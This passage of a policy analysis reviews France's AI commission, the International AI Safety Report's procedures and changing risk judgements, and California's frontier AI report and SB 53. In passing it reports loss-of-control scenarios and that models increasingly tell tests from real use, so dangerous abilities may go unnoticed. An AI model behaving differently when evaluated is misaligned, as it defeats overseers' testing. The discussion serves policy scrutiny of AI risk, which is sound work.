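| €5 billion of public money a year for five years | Over €2.5 billion in total from 2018 to early 2025 | Far smaller |
| €10 billion "France & AI" fund | Bpifrance's plan to invest up to €10 billion in AI by 2029 | Similar size, through an existing bank |
| More computing power in France | €109 billion of mostly private investment announced around the summit | Similar aim, partly foreign money |
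| New national strategy by mid-2024 | New phase announced in February 2025 | About seven months late |
| Network for evaluating AI | INESIA | Close match |
| International fund for public-interest AI | Current AI | Close match |
| World AI Organization | China proposed its own body in 2025 | Not adopted |
| 1% of new computing power for developing countries | None | Not adopted |

The clearest shortfall is in public spending. Just before the summit, the French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l’IA* (2025) put investment in AI research and technology since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. That is roughly €360 million a year over almost seven years, about one-fourteenth of what the commissioners wanted. In June 2026 the state promised a further €655 million, according to L'Informaticien's *L'État va investir 655 M€ dans l'IA pour la fonction publique*. Even if the state spent it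 all in one year, that would be only an eighth of the commission's annual figure. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called the sum derisory beside the hundreds of billions Americans are spending.

The €109 billion was different because companies and foreign investors promised most of it for data centres. This investment brings computing power to France but does not necessarily give French firms control of it, and control was the commissioners' reason for wanting the computing power. O had told the Senate he was worried about Europe subsidising data centres that European companies do not own.

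France's national auditors, the Cour des comptes, provide the nearest thing to an official check. Their November 2025 report on the national AI strategy divided the policy into three phases. Ministers had announced the second, on spreading AI through the economy, at the end of 2021, before the commission existed, and put it into practice mainly from 2023. Macron announced the third at the summit, and the government filled in the details over the following months. The commission's report therefore arrived partway through an existing programme, and some of what followed would have happened without it. The deputy Antoine Valentin has since raised the auditors' findings, alongside the government's €109 billion announcements, in a written question to the government (Valentin, in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*).

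Ministers also tend to credit the older strategy. In *Osez l'IA*, the government's plan to get more companies using AI, they described the plan as the last building block of the strategy that Macron launched in 2018. The commissioners had asked for much the same kind of plan, along with "AI cafés" where the public could discuss the technology. The National Digital Council, an advisory body that commission member Gilles Babinet co-chaired, turned the cafés into a national programme.

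The commissioners had also wanted the state to equip its own staff with AI. In June 2026 the government began giving all state employees several "sovereign" tools and barred them from using ChatGPT, to protect sensitive data. Imperatrice (2026) reported in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* that the tools run on a French model.

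## The International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, two months after France set up its commission, the governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support the *International AI Safety Report*. It is for about thirty governments that disagree about AI policy. It summarises existing research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks, but makes no recommendations, whereas the French commission had to make proposals for one country. Yoshua Bengio has chaired the project from the beginning.

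### Britain's part

British ministers first called the project the "State of Science" report, according to a UK government press release. They commissioned Bengio and put the secretariat in what is now the AI Security Institute, with a smaller team at Mila, his research institute in Montréal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen secretariat staff, nine of them at the British institute. The Crown owns the report's copyright. The UK government (2025) promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, but a year later the secretariat had not moved.

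Britain therefore runs a report whose text it doesn't control. Bengio wrote in the first two editions that it had been important to him that the government gave the scientists complete independence. Any British influence is probably in the choice of subject, since Britain called the Bletchley summit to discuss the safety of the most advanced AI, and the report has kept to that subject.

The UK government modelled the report's principles on those of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so one delegation can hold up a sentence for hours, whereas no government can block a sentence in Bengio's report. This makes the work faster and lets the writers be blunter, but it also means that no government has committed itself to anything in the text.

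The original plan was for two publications in 2024. The second slipped to the following January, and there have now been five.

| Publication | Date | Timed for | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul summit | Capabilities and risks, written in about six months by 75 experts |
| First full report | January 2025 | Paris summit | The same in more depth, by 96 experts |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | No summit | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
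| Second Key Update | November 2025 | No summit | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Delhi summit | Emerging risks only, by more than 100 experts |

### Who decides the wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules in a short list of principles and procedures. The chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. The secretariat recruits writers on his behalf, collects the advisory panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises him on making the text suitable for policymakers. The rules describe some of this work as administrative, but staff who sort thirty governments' comments and turn them into edits have some influence on the text, even though the chair approves it.

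For the second edition, Bengio had two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads and about thirty other writers. The outside reviewers came from 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. The writers considered all the comments and used the ones they thought appropriate.

In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that he had excluded companies from the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. He acknowledged that they do much of the research the report cites and invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the first full report. OpenAI joined the reviewers of the second, but no Chinese developer was among them, which is a gap given how many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

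The advisory panel only loosely represents states. Each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate one person, and the UN, the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, have nominees too. Some panel members are officials and many are professors. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. The rules require the panel to meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts, and Bengio and colleagues stress that it gave "technical feedback only".

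If the panel can't agree, the chair decides. Members who still object after reading a near-final draft may have their view printed as a footnote or in an appendix. One member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, did so in the interim edition. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever governments did. He also wanted more on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and thought it a significant omission that the report didn't discuss assessing AI systems for their effect on human rights before release.

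The contents pages of the two full reports list no section for differing views. The members may have agreed by then, or the writers may have dealt with their objections during drafting. Outsiders can't tell which, because the rules allow dissenting views in the text but don't require anyone to publish the comments or replies.

Another of the 2024 principles is openness about contributors' interests. The reports list each contributor's main affiliation and, in a few cases, note that an adviser later moved to a company such as Meta. This helps, but affiliations don't show shareholdings, consulting fees or campaigning. Bengio's entry for 2026 mentions LawZero, a non-profit he started in 2025 to develop safer forms of AI. He therefore has a professional stake in how seriously governments take the risks his report describes.

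Britain wrote the detailed procedures for the two versions of the first report, and the principles call for a review before any later report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page that hosts them shows only one change since then, to the list of panel members. Even so, the second edition seems to have followed much the same procedure.

### Which sources the writers accept

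Much AI research appears online as preprints, before any journal has reviewed it, and a report that waited for journals would be a year or two out of date. The International AI Safety Report therefore accepts work without peer review but commits to citing only high-quality sources. According to the interim edition, a high-quality source makes an original contribution, engages with earlier research, answers possible objections in good faith, describes its methods and their limits, and has influenced other scientists.

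These are reasonable criteria, but the writers can't always apply them strictly. A paper that came out a month before the cut-off has not had time to influence anybody. Company documents are a bigger difficulty, because companies often don't describe their methods fully. The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), reported that a recent model had scored 100% and 80% on two simulated tasks about producing and delivering a biological weapon. It added that details of the tests were not available, so the writers couldn't say how well the tests captured the practical difficulties. The source was weak by their own criteria, but they used it because nobody else had tested the model on those tasks.

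The International AI Safety Report marks many references with an asterisk, apparently those that come from AI companies. Other commissioned reports could usefully copy this simple habit. It lets readers see at a glance, for example, that much of the evidence about state-backed hackers using AI comes from the companies whose models the hackers used.

The second edition also includes material beyond summaries of published research. The Forecasting Research Institute helped produce forecasts of AI capabilities, and the OECD wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. These forecasts and scenarios give ministers something more concrete to plan with than a statement that experts disagree, though the scenarios depend on the OECD's judgement.

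### Ordinary words for uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report mostly expresses uncertainty in ordinary words. It calls an outcome plausible, the evidence limited or a question open, and readers have to decide for themselves how strong those statements are. IPCC reports use a fixed vocabulary instead, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

Bengio and colleagues graded their claims most carefully in a table about cyber-attacks. They judged it "very likely" that AI had contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because models can clearly do this work and several sources report that many attackers use them for it. For online influence operations they gave only the second reason and wrote "likely". They thought that AI had played a limited part in the growing theft of data and passwords, probably secondary to other causes. Readers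 can see which evidence separates "very likely" from "likely". That is arguably more useful than a percentage without reasons, since nobody could have calculated the percentage.

The reports' wording can also hide a change in standard. In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of the two Key Updates (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported that the best AI systems could do software tasks that take a person over two hours, with 50% reliability. Four months later, the second full report put the tasks that AI agents could "reliably" complete at about half an hour. Models had not got worse, so the second report was almost certainly using a stricter test of reliability, but a minister who read both could easily be confused.

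The reports are vaguest about disagreement between experts. According to the first full report, some experts consider it implausible that people could lose control of AI within several years, some consider it likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. Like Britain's 2023 paper, which refers to "many experts" on both sides, the report doesn't show how many people hold each view.

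The definition of loss of control also changed a little. It referred to "potential future scenarios" in 2024, "hypothetical future scenarios" in January 2025, and simply "scenarios" in the executive summary of February 2026. All three editions stated that current systems lacked the abilities needed, but the last added that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed.

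### Biological weapons, edition by edition

The writers revised their view of biological weapons more than almost anything else, and company tests prompted most of the changes.

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024, concluded that general-purpose AI posed no clear current threat in biology. Only a few studies had measured whether AI helped people more than the internet did, and their results were mixed. Nobody had tested whether a model helps people with practical laboratory work. The report judged that there was too little research to assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks.

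By January 2025 the chapter also covered chemical weapons and expressed much more concern, mainly because of OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. Evaluators preferred o1's plans for producing biological weapons to those written by people with relevant doctorates 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to the experts' 80% of the time, compared with 55% for the older GPT-4. OpenAI raised its rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium".

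The International AI Safety Report now stated that the evidence suggested AI was helping novices to create or obtain such weapons. This went further than OpenAI's tests, which had not measured how useful o1 was to novices, as the report acknowledged. The evaluators had also judged only written plans and had not tested whether a beginner could carry them out. The report noted that o1 often left out crucial safety warnings, for instance that one step would produce an explosive, so a novice who followed its instructions might have been hurt before making a weapon.

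The February 2026 edition is more alarming about what AI models know, but more cautious about how much they help people in practice. It cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments, but it calls the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". One experiment, which Anthropic reported with its Claude Opus 4 model, found that AI without safeguards gave substantial help on tasks standing in for acquiring a weapon. Earlier experiments had found little or no effect, but they used models that are now obsolete and small groups of people who may not have been representative.

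The 2026 report relied instead on what companies had done. During 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards after tests gave early warning that the models might help people make such weapons, or could not rule it out. In 2024 the lack of evidence that AI helped had been treated as reassuring, but in 2026 the companies' inability to show that it didn't help was treated as a reason for concern. Both readings are defensible. The second makes more sense for models that know more than most specialists, but it can also justify precautions indefinitely, because nobody can prove that a model is harmless.

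Better experiments would help, but according to the report, they are rare for legal reasons. A researcher who tests whether AI helps people make a real weapon might break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, had helped fund another uplift study but had not reported the results. The AI Security Institute's virus study came out in December 2025, just too late for the second edition.

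The second edition also covers specialised biological design tools. One study classed 23% of the best tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 such tools.

### Advice without recommendations

The 2024 principles rule out policy recommendations. The International AI Safety Report argues that governments have to decide how cautious to be when evidence is unclear, a problem it calls the "evidence dilemma". The rule probably also allows the project to continue, because China, the EU and Saudi Arabia all have nominees on the panel and can accept a summary of virology research, but would not agree on a licensing scheme.

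The rule has not kept all advice out of the text. The interim report's conclusion made a mild recommendation, citing the precautionary principle in arguing that the world urgently needed to reach agreement and fund work on the risks. The second edition's chapter on cyber-attacks says that policymakers must balance quick responses, support for open research, and safeguards that limit the spread of hacking tools. Its executive summary effectively recommends that companies use several layers of safeguards, because any single one can fail.

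When journalists asked Clare what governments should take from the second edition, he kept to the rule against endorsing policies. China Daily quoted him as saying that the priority, whatever one's politics, was to better understand the "potentially quite wild situation that we're in". The advice is sincere, but a government could follow it for years without doing anything about the risks.

### The United States leaves the panel

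The first full report listed an American panel member, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. In July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page still listed a Commerce official, deputy general counsel Abby Warren. The United States was missing from the panel in the second edition, published in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a notice on Bengio's website, puts the number of nominating nations at 29, down from 30.

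Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment, so the reason is unknown. The refusal may have had little to do with the text. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, and it opposed AI rules at the Delhi summit later in February, according to the news site Common Dreams. If it had objected only to certain passages, it could also have asked to have its disagreement printed, as Ireland's nominee had done.

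The panel gives technical feedback and endorses no policy, so it is unclear what there was to sign. But the project's organizers have described the panel's role in stronger terms. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) announced that the panel "backed" the report. According to the British government's page, panel members will also share and promote the report's findings in their own countries. A government that wanted to avoid international statements on AI risk could reasonably have seen membership as a commitment.

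The report lost very little scientific expertise through the American refusal. Researchers at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and other American universities helped to write the second edition, and the leading American companies reviewed it. The refusal did weaken the report politically. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government has more power over them than the other 29 governments put together, and its officials no longer have any duty to promote the findings at home.

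### Tone, company evidence and age

Seoighe's complaint that the interim edition was too negative is partly justified. In his note in that edition, Bengio wrote that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him, but he didn't mention the complaint. The interim text mentions AI's promise for education, medicine and research, and says that nothing about the future is inevitable. But it deliberately doesn't assess the benefits, which it calls vast, so a minister who reads nothing else will get a lopsided picture of AI. The remedy is to read something else as well, since a report on risks that spent half its length on benefits would be less useful.

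The writers' selection is less open to criticism, because people with very different views took part. Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Bengio's fear that AI could cause human extinction, and the AI sceptic Arvind Narayanan both advised on the second edition. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers.

The scope has moved further from what Seoighe wanted. The first full report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. After consultations, Bengio and colleagues cut these from the second edition to focus on risks at the frontier of AI, and left broader effects to others, including the new UN panel. This was sensible because people are more likely to read a short report. But readers can no longer use one document to compare the evidence for a present harm, such as biased hiring, with the evidence for a future one.

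Reliance on company evidence is a more serious weakness, as the biology chapter shows. The same company builds the model, designs the test, chooses what to publish and sells the product. It can benefit from a frightening result, which makes the model look powerful, or from a reassuring one, which makes it easier to sell. Claims that hurt a company's business are therefore the most believable. Extra safeguards annoy customers and cost money to build, so Anthropic's decision to add them to Claude Opus 4 is better evidence of real concern than a press release would be. The report has no better source for many questions, and its asterisks at least make the dependence visible.

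Any yearly report on AI also goes out of date quickly. The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced that o3 had beaten every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note in his own name, saying that until recently he had thought one of those tests was out of reach. He told readers to keep in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had improved since the writers finished.

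Bengio and his colleagues published the two Key Updates between full editions because changes could now happen within months or even weeks. The first reported that, as of August 2025, the best models could answer about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across more than 100 fields. In November 2026, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), covered safeguards and concluded that it was often uncertain how well they prevented harm.

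The second edition is also out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real-world cyber-attack carried out autonomously from start to finish. Five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The report had correctly described the evidence available at the time, but a minister who relied on that sentence in August would have been badly misinformed.

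The reports' descriptions of what is unknown have lasted better. For example, they explained that a rise in cyber-attacks might be due to AI or only to better detection, and that incident reports rarely show which. Governments could use that passage for several years, and it might persuade one of them to collect better data.

### What governments have done with it

Reports without recommendations have few visible effects on law, and official uses of this one so far look more like publicity than documented adoption of its findings.

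The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) page introduces the first full report, explains its purpose and names the Australians who contributed. The government updated the page in June 2026, so it evidently still considers the report worth recommending. The page shows that Australia has circulated the report, but not that the findings changed any Australian rule.

Ministers have also written forewords for the reports, and two of them found support in them for what their governments already wanted. The most specific foreword is by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, in the second edition. He highlighted testing models, setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if its model reaches a certain ability. He then turned to fair access to computing power and data, which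 mattered more to his government and which the report mostly doesn't cover. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and help people adopt it.

South Korea, France and India each hosted a summit around the time of a new edition, which guaranteed the report an audience but not much influence over the agenda. The Paris summit was mostly about investment. By the Delhi summit, Bengio's report had been giving governments a scientific basis for policy for almost two years, and Narayan expected the second edition to be showcased there. But according to Common Dreams, the UN's speaker told delegates that policy could not rest on guesswork and pointed them to the new UN scientific panel as the place to start.

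The panel may be the report's most important channel of influence. Its members have included Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models; Guillaume Avrin, who coordinated France's national AI strategy; and Denise Wong of Singapore's media and technology regulator. Officials like these read the drafts, argue about them and go back to work on national policy. They have no reason to cite the report when they use what they learned from it, so it could have a fair amount of influence that outsiders cannot document.

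## The California frontier AI report and the law that followed, 2024 to 2026

The influence of California's frontier AI report is much easier to trace than that of the *International AI Safety Report*. The state's frontier AI law names the working group that wrote the California report, and legislative staff compared the bill with the report topic by topic. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, three months after the report came out and exactly a year after he vetoed a much stricter bill. But many of the law's provisions are older than the report.

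### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut it down fully. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and created a state Board of Frontier Models. If a model killed someone or damaged property, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

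The legislature passed SB 1047 with broad support, although Nancy Pelosi and other federal politicians from California shared the industry's fear that it would hold back innovation, according to Tech Policy Press. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that his main complaint was that the bill put strict standards on large systems regardless of how people used them. He also argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

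The day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would help the state design guardrails. He also ordered state agencies to do more to assess potential catastrophes (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Google thanked him and said it looked forward to working with his initiative (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The bill's sponsors considered the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

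### The authors and their interests

Fortune (2024) described Li as a vocal opponent of SB 1047 who had argued in an op-ed that it would harm American innovation. It also noted that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the start-up's main investors, had campaigned against the bill. The bill was unlikely to affect World Labs directly, since the company would have had to spend almost half its capital on training a single model before it applied. Li's stake was mostly in the general climate for AI start-ups and in an opinion she had already published.

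The governor had therefore asked an opponent of the vetoed bill to help write the report that would inform its replacement, and he chose no equally prominent supporter as a co-lead. The reviewers were more mixed. Yoshua Bengio and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had publicly backed SB 1047. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board, Miles Brundage had worked on policy at OpenAI, and Ion Stoica of Berkeley had co-founded the data and AI company Databricks.

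The report discloses none of this. Bommasani and colleagues list the 23 authors with their universities or think tank, "for identification purposes only", and include no declaration of interests. Percy Liang, a senior adviser, is listed as a Stanford professor, although he also co-founded Together AI, a company that hosts open models. Brundage is listed with no affiliation. The authors wrote as independent scholars and their institutions took no position, which protects the institutions but tells readers little about the authors' interests.

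Some of the authors also had a professional stake in the evidence. The report's main source on corporate secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, helped create at Stanford. The 14 developers the index scored in 2024 averaged 34% for openness about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. The index is a sensible source, and few others exist, but the text doesn't mention his role in creating it. For the chapter on incident reporting, a footnote does disclose that some of the authors had also written the federal advisory recommendation on which the chapter builds.

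### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

The working group drew its account of what AI can do and what might go wrong largely from the first full *International AI Safety Report*, and added material from documents that companies published in early 2025. It ran no experiments or forecasts of its own, and did not produce the empirical analysis that Newsom had found missing. Its original contribution is a set of historical case studies, which it used to argue about how a government should act when the evidence is incomplete.

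Bommasani and colleagues took a broad view of evidence because the science of testing AI is immature. They accepted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries, as well as harms that had already happened. As an example, they noted that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. That reasoning is persuasive for nuclear weapons because the physics is well understood, but it is less helpful for a future AI system, whose behaviour nobody can derive from an established theory.

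The California report recounts three histories at length, including that of the early internet. Engineers designed the network for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was meant to count the machines online but compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses alone, and the network then grew too large to rebuild. The report concludes that early choices are hard to reverse, so developers should build safety in at the start and governments should act while they still can.

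The second history was about consumer products, mainly cigarettes. Tobacco companies publicly stressed doubt that smoking was harmful, though their own research confirmed it. The first federal warning, in 1966, was one mild line on the packet, and weaker federal rules overrode tougher state ones. The companies settled with state attorneys general in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. From this the report concluded that governments should make companies disclose what they know about risks, and should have someone independent check it.

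The third case was about oil and gas. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately from the 1970s onwards, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. According to the report, outside assessment would have given policymakers better information sooner. The report also used the case to defend simulations as evidence, since the models had been right decades before most of the damage occurred.

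The report also gave shorter examples of regulation working. Regulators re-examine pesticides as the science changes, and they offer emergency exemptions and grants as well as fines. Building codes specify details as small as the height of a stair without stopping people from building houses. The federal government required seat belts nine years after Volvo's first modern design in 1959, and the report warned that there would be much less time to act on AI.

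The choice of cases favours early action. Tobacco, fossil fuels and insecure networks all did serious harm, so in hindsight any earlier warning looks wise. The report includes no technology whose dangers people overestimated, or where hasty rules did more harm than good. The cases are good evidence that companies sometimes hide what they know, but they can't show how often governments make mistakes by regulating early, which a sceptical legislator would want to know.

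The internet case is also the loosest comparison. The report blamed large losses today on the missed opportunity to design the network better in the 1970s, and put losses to consumers at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP a year. But much of the crime behind those losses depends on tricking people into handing over passwords or money, which better network design would not have prevented.

Some people who commented on the draft objected to the comparisons because AI companies publish safety frameworks and test results voluntarily, which tobacco companies never did. The draft had already said that it did not mean to accuse AI companies of the same motives. Its recommendations don't depend on bad motives, because even an honest company knows more about its model than the public does and may be tempted to disclose less when a competitor is catching up.

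### Three weeks of comments

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. More than 60 people and organisations replied. Universities, businesses and non-profits each sent at least a quarter of the submissions. The group summarised the comments without naming anyone, as it had promised, so readers can't tell whether a given objection came from a professor or from a company that would have to comply.

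The final report of 17 June has more evidence of danger than the draft, including OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices make known biological weapons, and a Google model that had passed an early warning threshold for cyber-attacks. It is more critical of thresholds that use computation alone. It also has more on whistleblowers who are not employees, the risk that courts would treat compulsory disclosure as compelled speech, and conflicts between state and federal rules, which had become urgent because Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

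The final report rejects or sets aside other comments. Several people wanted a precise definition of a reportable incident, but the report advises starting with a "tightly defined set of harms" without supplying a definition. Several doubted that California had enough technical staff to regulate AI. The report summarises this concern under topics outside its scope, although incident reports are of little use if the people receiving them cannot understand them.

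### How SB 53 changed

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the report was published, and the Senate passed it on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The first version only stated an intent to legislate and mentioned the working group's findings as one possible basis, according to LegiPlex. The bill's title then covered foundation models, whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. The whistleblower protections and CalCompute both came from SB 1047.

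On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener amended the bill to require published safety protocols, a report on each new model, and prompt reporting of serious incidents. A week later, *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compared these requirements with passages from the report. It found that the bill covered most of the report's main topics but not independent evaluation. It argued that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves without oversight, just as "a teacher would not allow students to grade their own exams." Wiener agreed to add annual audits, starting in 2030 so that a market of qualified auditors could develop. The committee passed the bill 10 to 0.

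By September the bill no longer included the audits. In its next analysis, on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Assembly passed it the next day. The Senate then agreed to the changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate had passed the much thinner May version by 37 to 0.

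| Subject | Working group's advice | Bill after the July hearing | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose training data, safety and security practices, testing, and effects in use | Published safety protocol, report on each model with the reasons for releasing it, published assessments of internal use | Published safety framework, shorter report on each model, internal-use assessments sent to the state in confidence |
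| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger; any theft of a model's weights counts | Same deadlines; theft counts only if someone dies or is hurt |
| Whistleblower protection | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and board members | Only employees responsible for critical safety risks |
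| Third-party evaluation | Legal protection for outside researchers; disclosure of evaluators' access and independence | Audits from 2030; disclosure of evaluators' access and independence; no protection for researchers | No audits; disclosure of how far evaluators were involved; no protection for researchers |
| Thresholds | Don't use computation alone; avoid generic tests of company size; allow updates | 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue; Attorney General can revise | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue; a state department recommends changes |

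Even with these deletions, the law lets the Attorney General enforce what used to be voluntary promises. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer still writes the framework, and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come from a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyber-attacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. This follows the report's advice to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as a search engine. The legislators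 left out two subjects on which the report had recommended more disclosure. One is where training data comes from, which another California law partly covers. The other is how people use the models, the subject on which the Stanford index had found the companies most secretive.

### Why the audits disappeared

The trade groups' published complaints were mainly about cost and confidentiality. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that reports on internal use might leak to criminals or foreign governments, that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error, and that existing law already protected whistleblowers. The letter quoted in the September analysis doesn't discuss audits, but the July analysis had recorded doubts about whether there were enough qualified auditors.

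Dropping the audits was a smaller departure from the report than it looks. The report distinguishes contractors hired by a developer from independent outsiders, and it praises the outsiders for having no commercial or contractual ties to AI companies. Under the July bill, each developer would have chosen and paid its own auditor, who would have checked whether the company was following its own protocol, not whether the model was safe. Such audits are useful, and company accounts are audited the same way, but they are not quite what the working group had described.

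The report's more distinctive idea was a legal "safe harbor" for independent researchers. Companies' terms of service often let them ban people who probe a model for weaknesses, or threaten those people with legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for protection in 2024. A safe harbor would cost the state almost nothing and would not require a new profession of auditors. Neither version of SB 53 that the committee analysed included one.

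The September amendments also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that outside auditors and the specialists whom companies hire to attack their models would have no protection under the bill. These people are among the most likely to discover a hidden danger.

### The argument over company size

Both sides quoted the report in the dispute over who should have to comply. The report advised against using computation alone to decide this, and in July the committee responded by adding a revenue test. The $100 million threshold came from a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. But the report had also cautioned against generic tests of company size, because small companies can build dangerous models. The trade groups quoted that passage against the bill, along with the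 report's example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The trade groups' objection had merit, but the legislature responded by raising the revenue test to $500 million, which exempted more companies from the main duties. Smaller developers above the computing threshold still have to report incidents and publish basic information about their models. The law would not have covered DeepSeek's early 2025 models under either revenue figure, because outside estimates put their training well below 10^26 operations.

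Anthropic supported the final bill, arguing in a letter that the law would formalise what Anthropic and other leading companies already did, and would keep competition from pushing companies to disclose less. The argument is sound, and it also suits a company that already does the work of publishing and would like its rivals to do it too. The letter is fairly good evidence that SB 53 required little new of the most careful developers.

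The changes to thresholds also took power from the executive. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered. Under the final version, the Department of Technology makes a recommendation each year and the legislature has to pass any change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The working group had wanted thresholds that the state could adjust quickly, but a yearly recommendation followed by a new law is slow compared with how fast developers learn to train equally good models with less computation.

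The maximum fine also fell, from $10 million for the worst repeat violations to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. In his veto message, Newsom had called for "severe consequences for bad actors".

### How much the report added

This report has more documented uptake than any described so far. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), names the working group in the third of its legislative findings. In the July text, that finding credits the group with "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". When Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, the Office of the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law built on the report's recommendations. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar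 welcomed the law as a move towards their principles, although Li had opposed the previous bill.

Wiener's July findings also repeat several of the report's principles almost word for word, with one notable omission. The report's sixth principle names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as "key instruments" of transparency, but the bill's version leaves out third-party evaluations.

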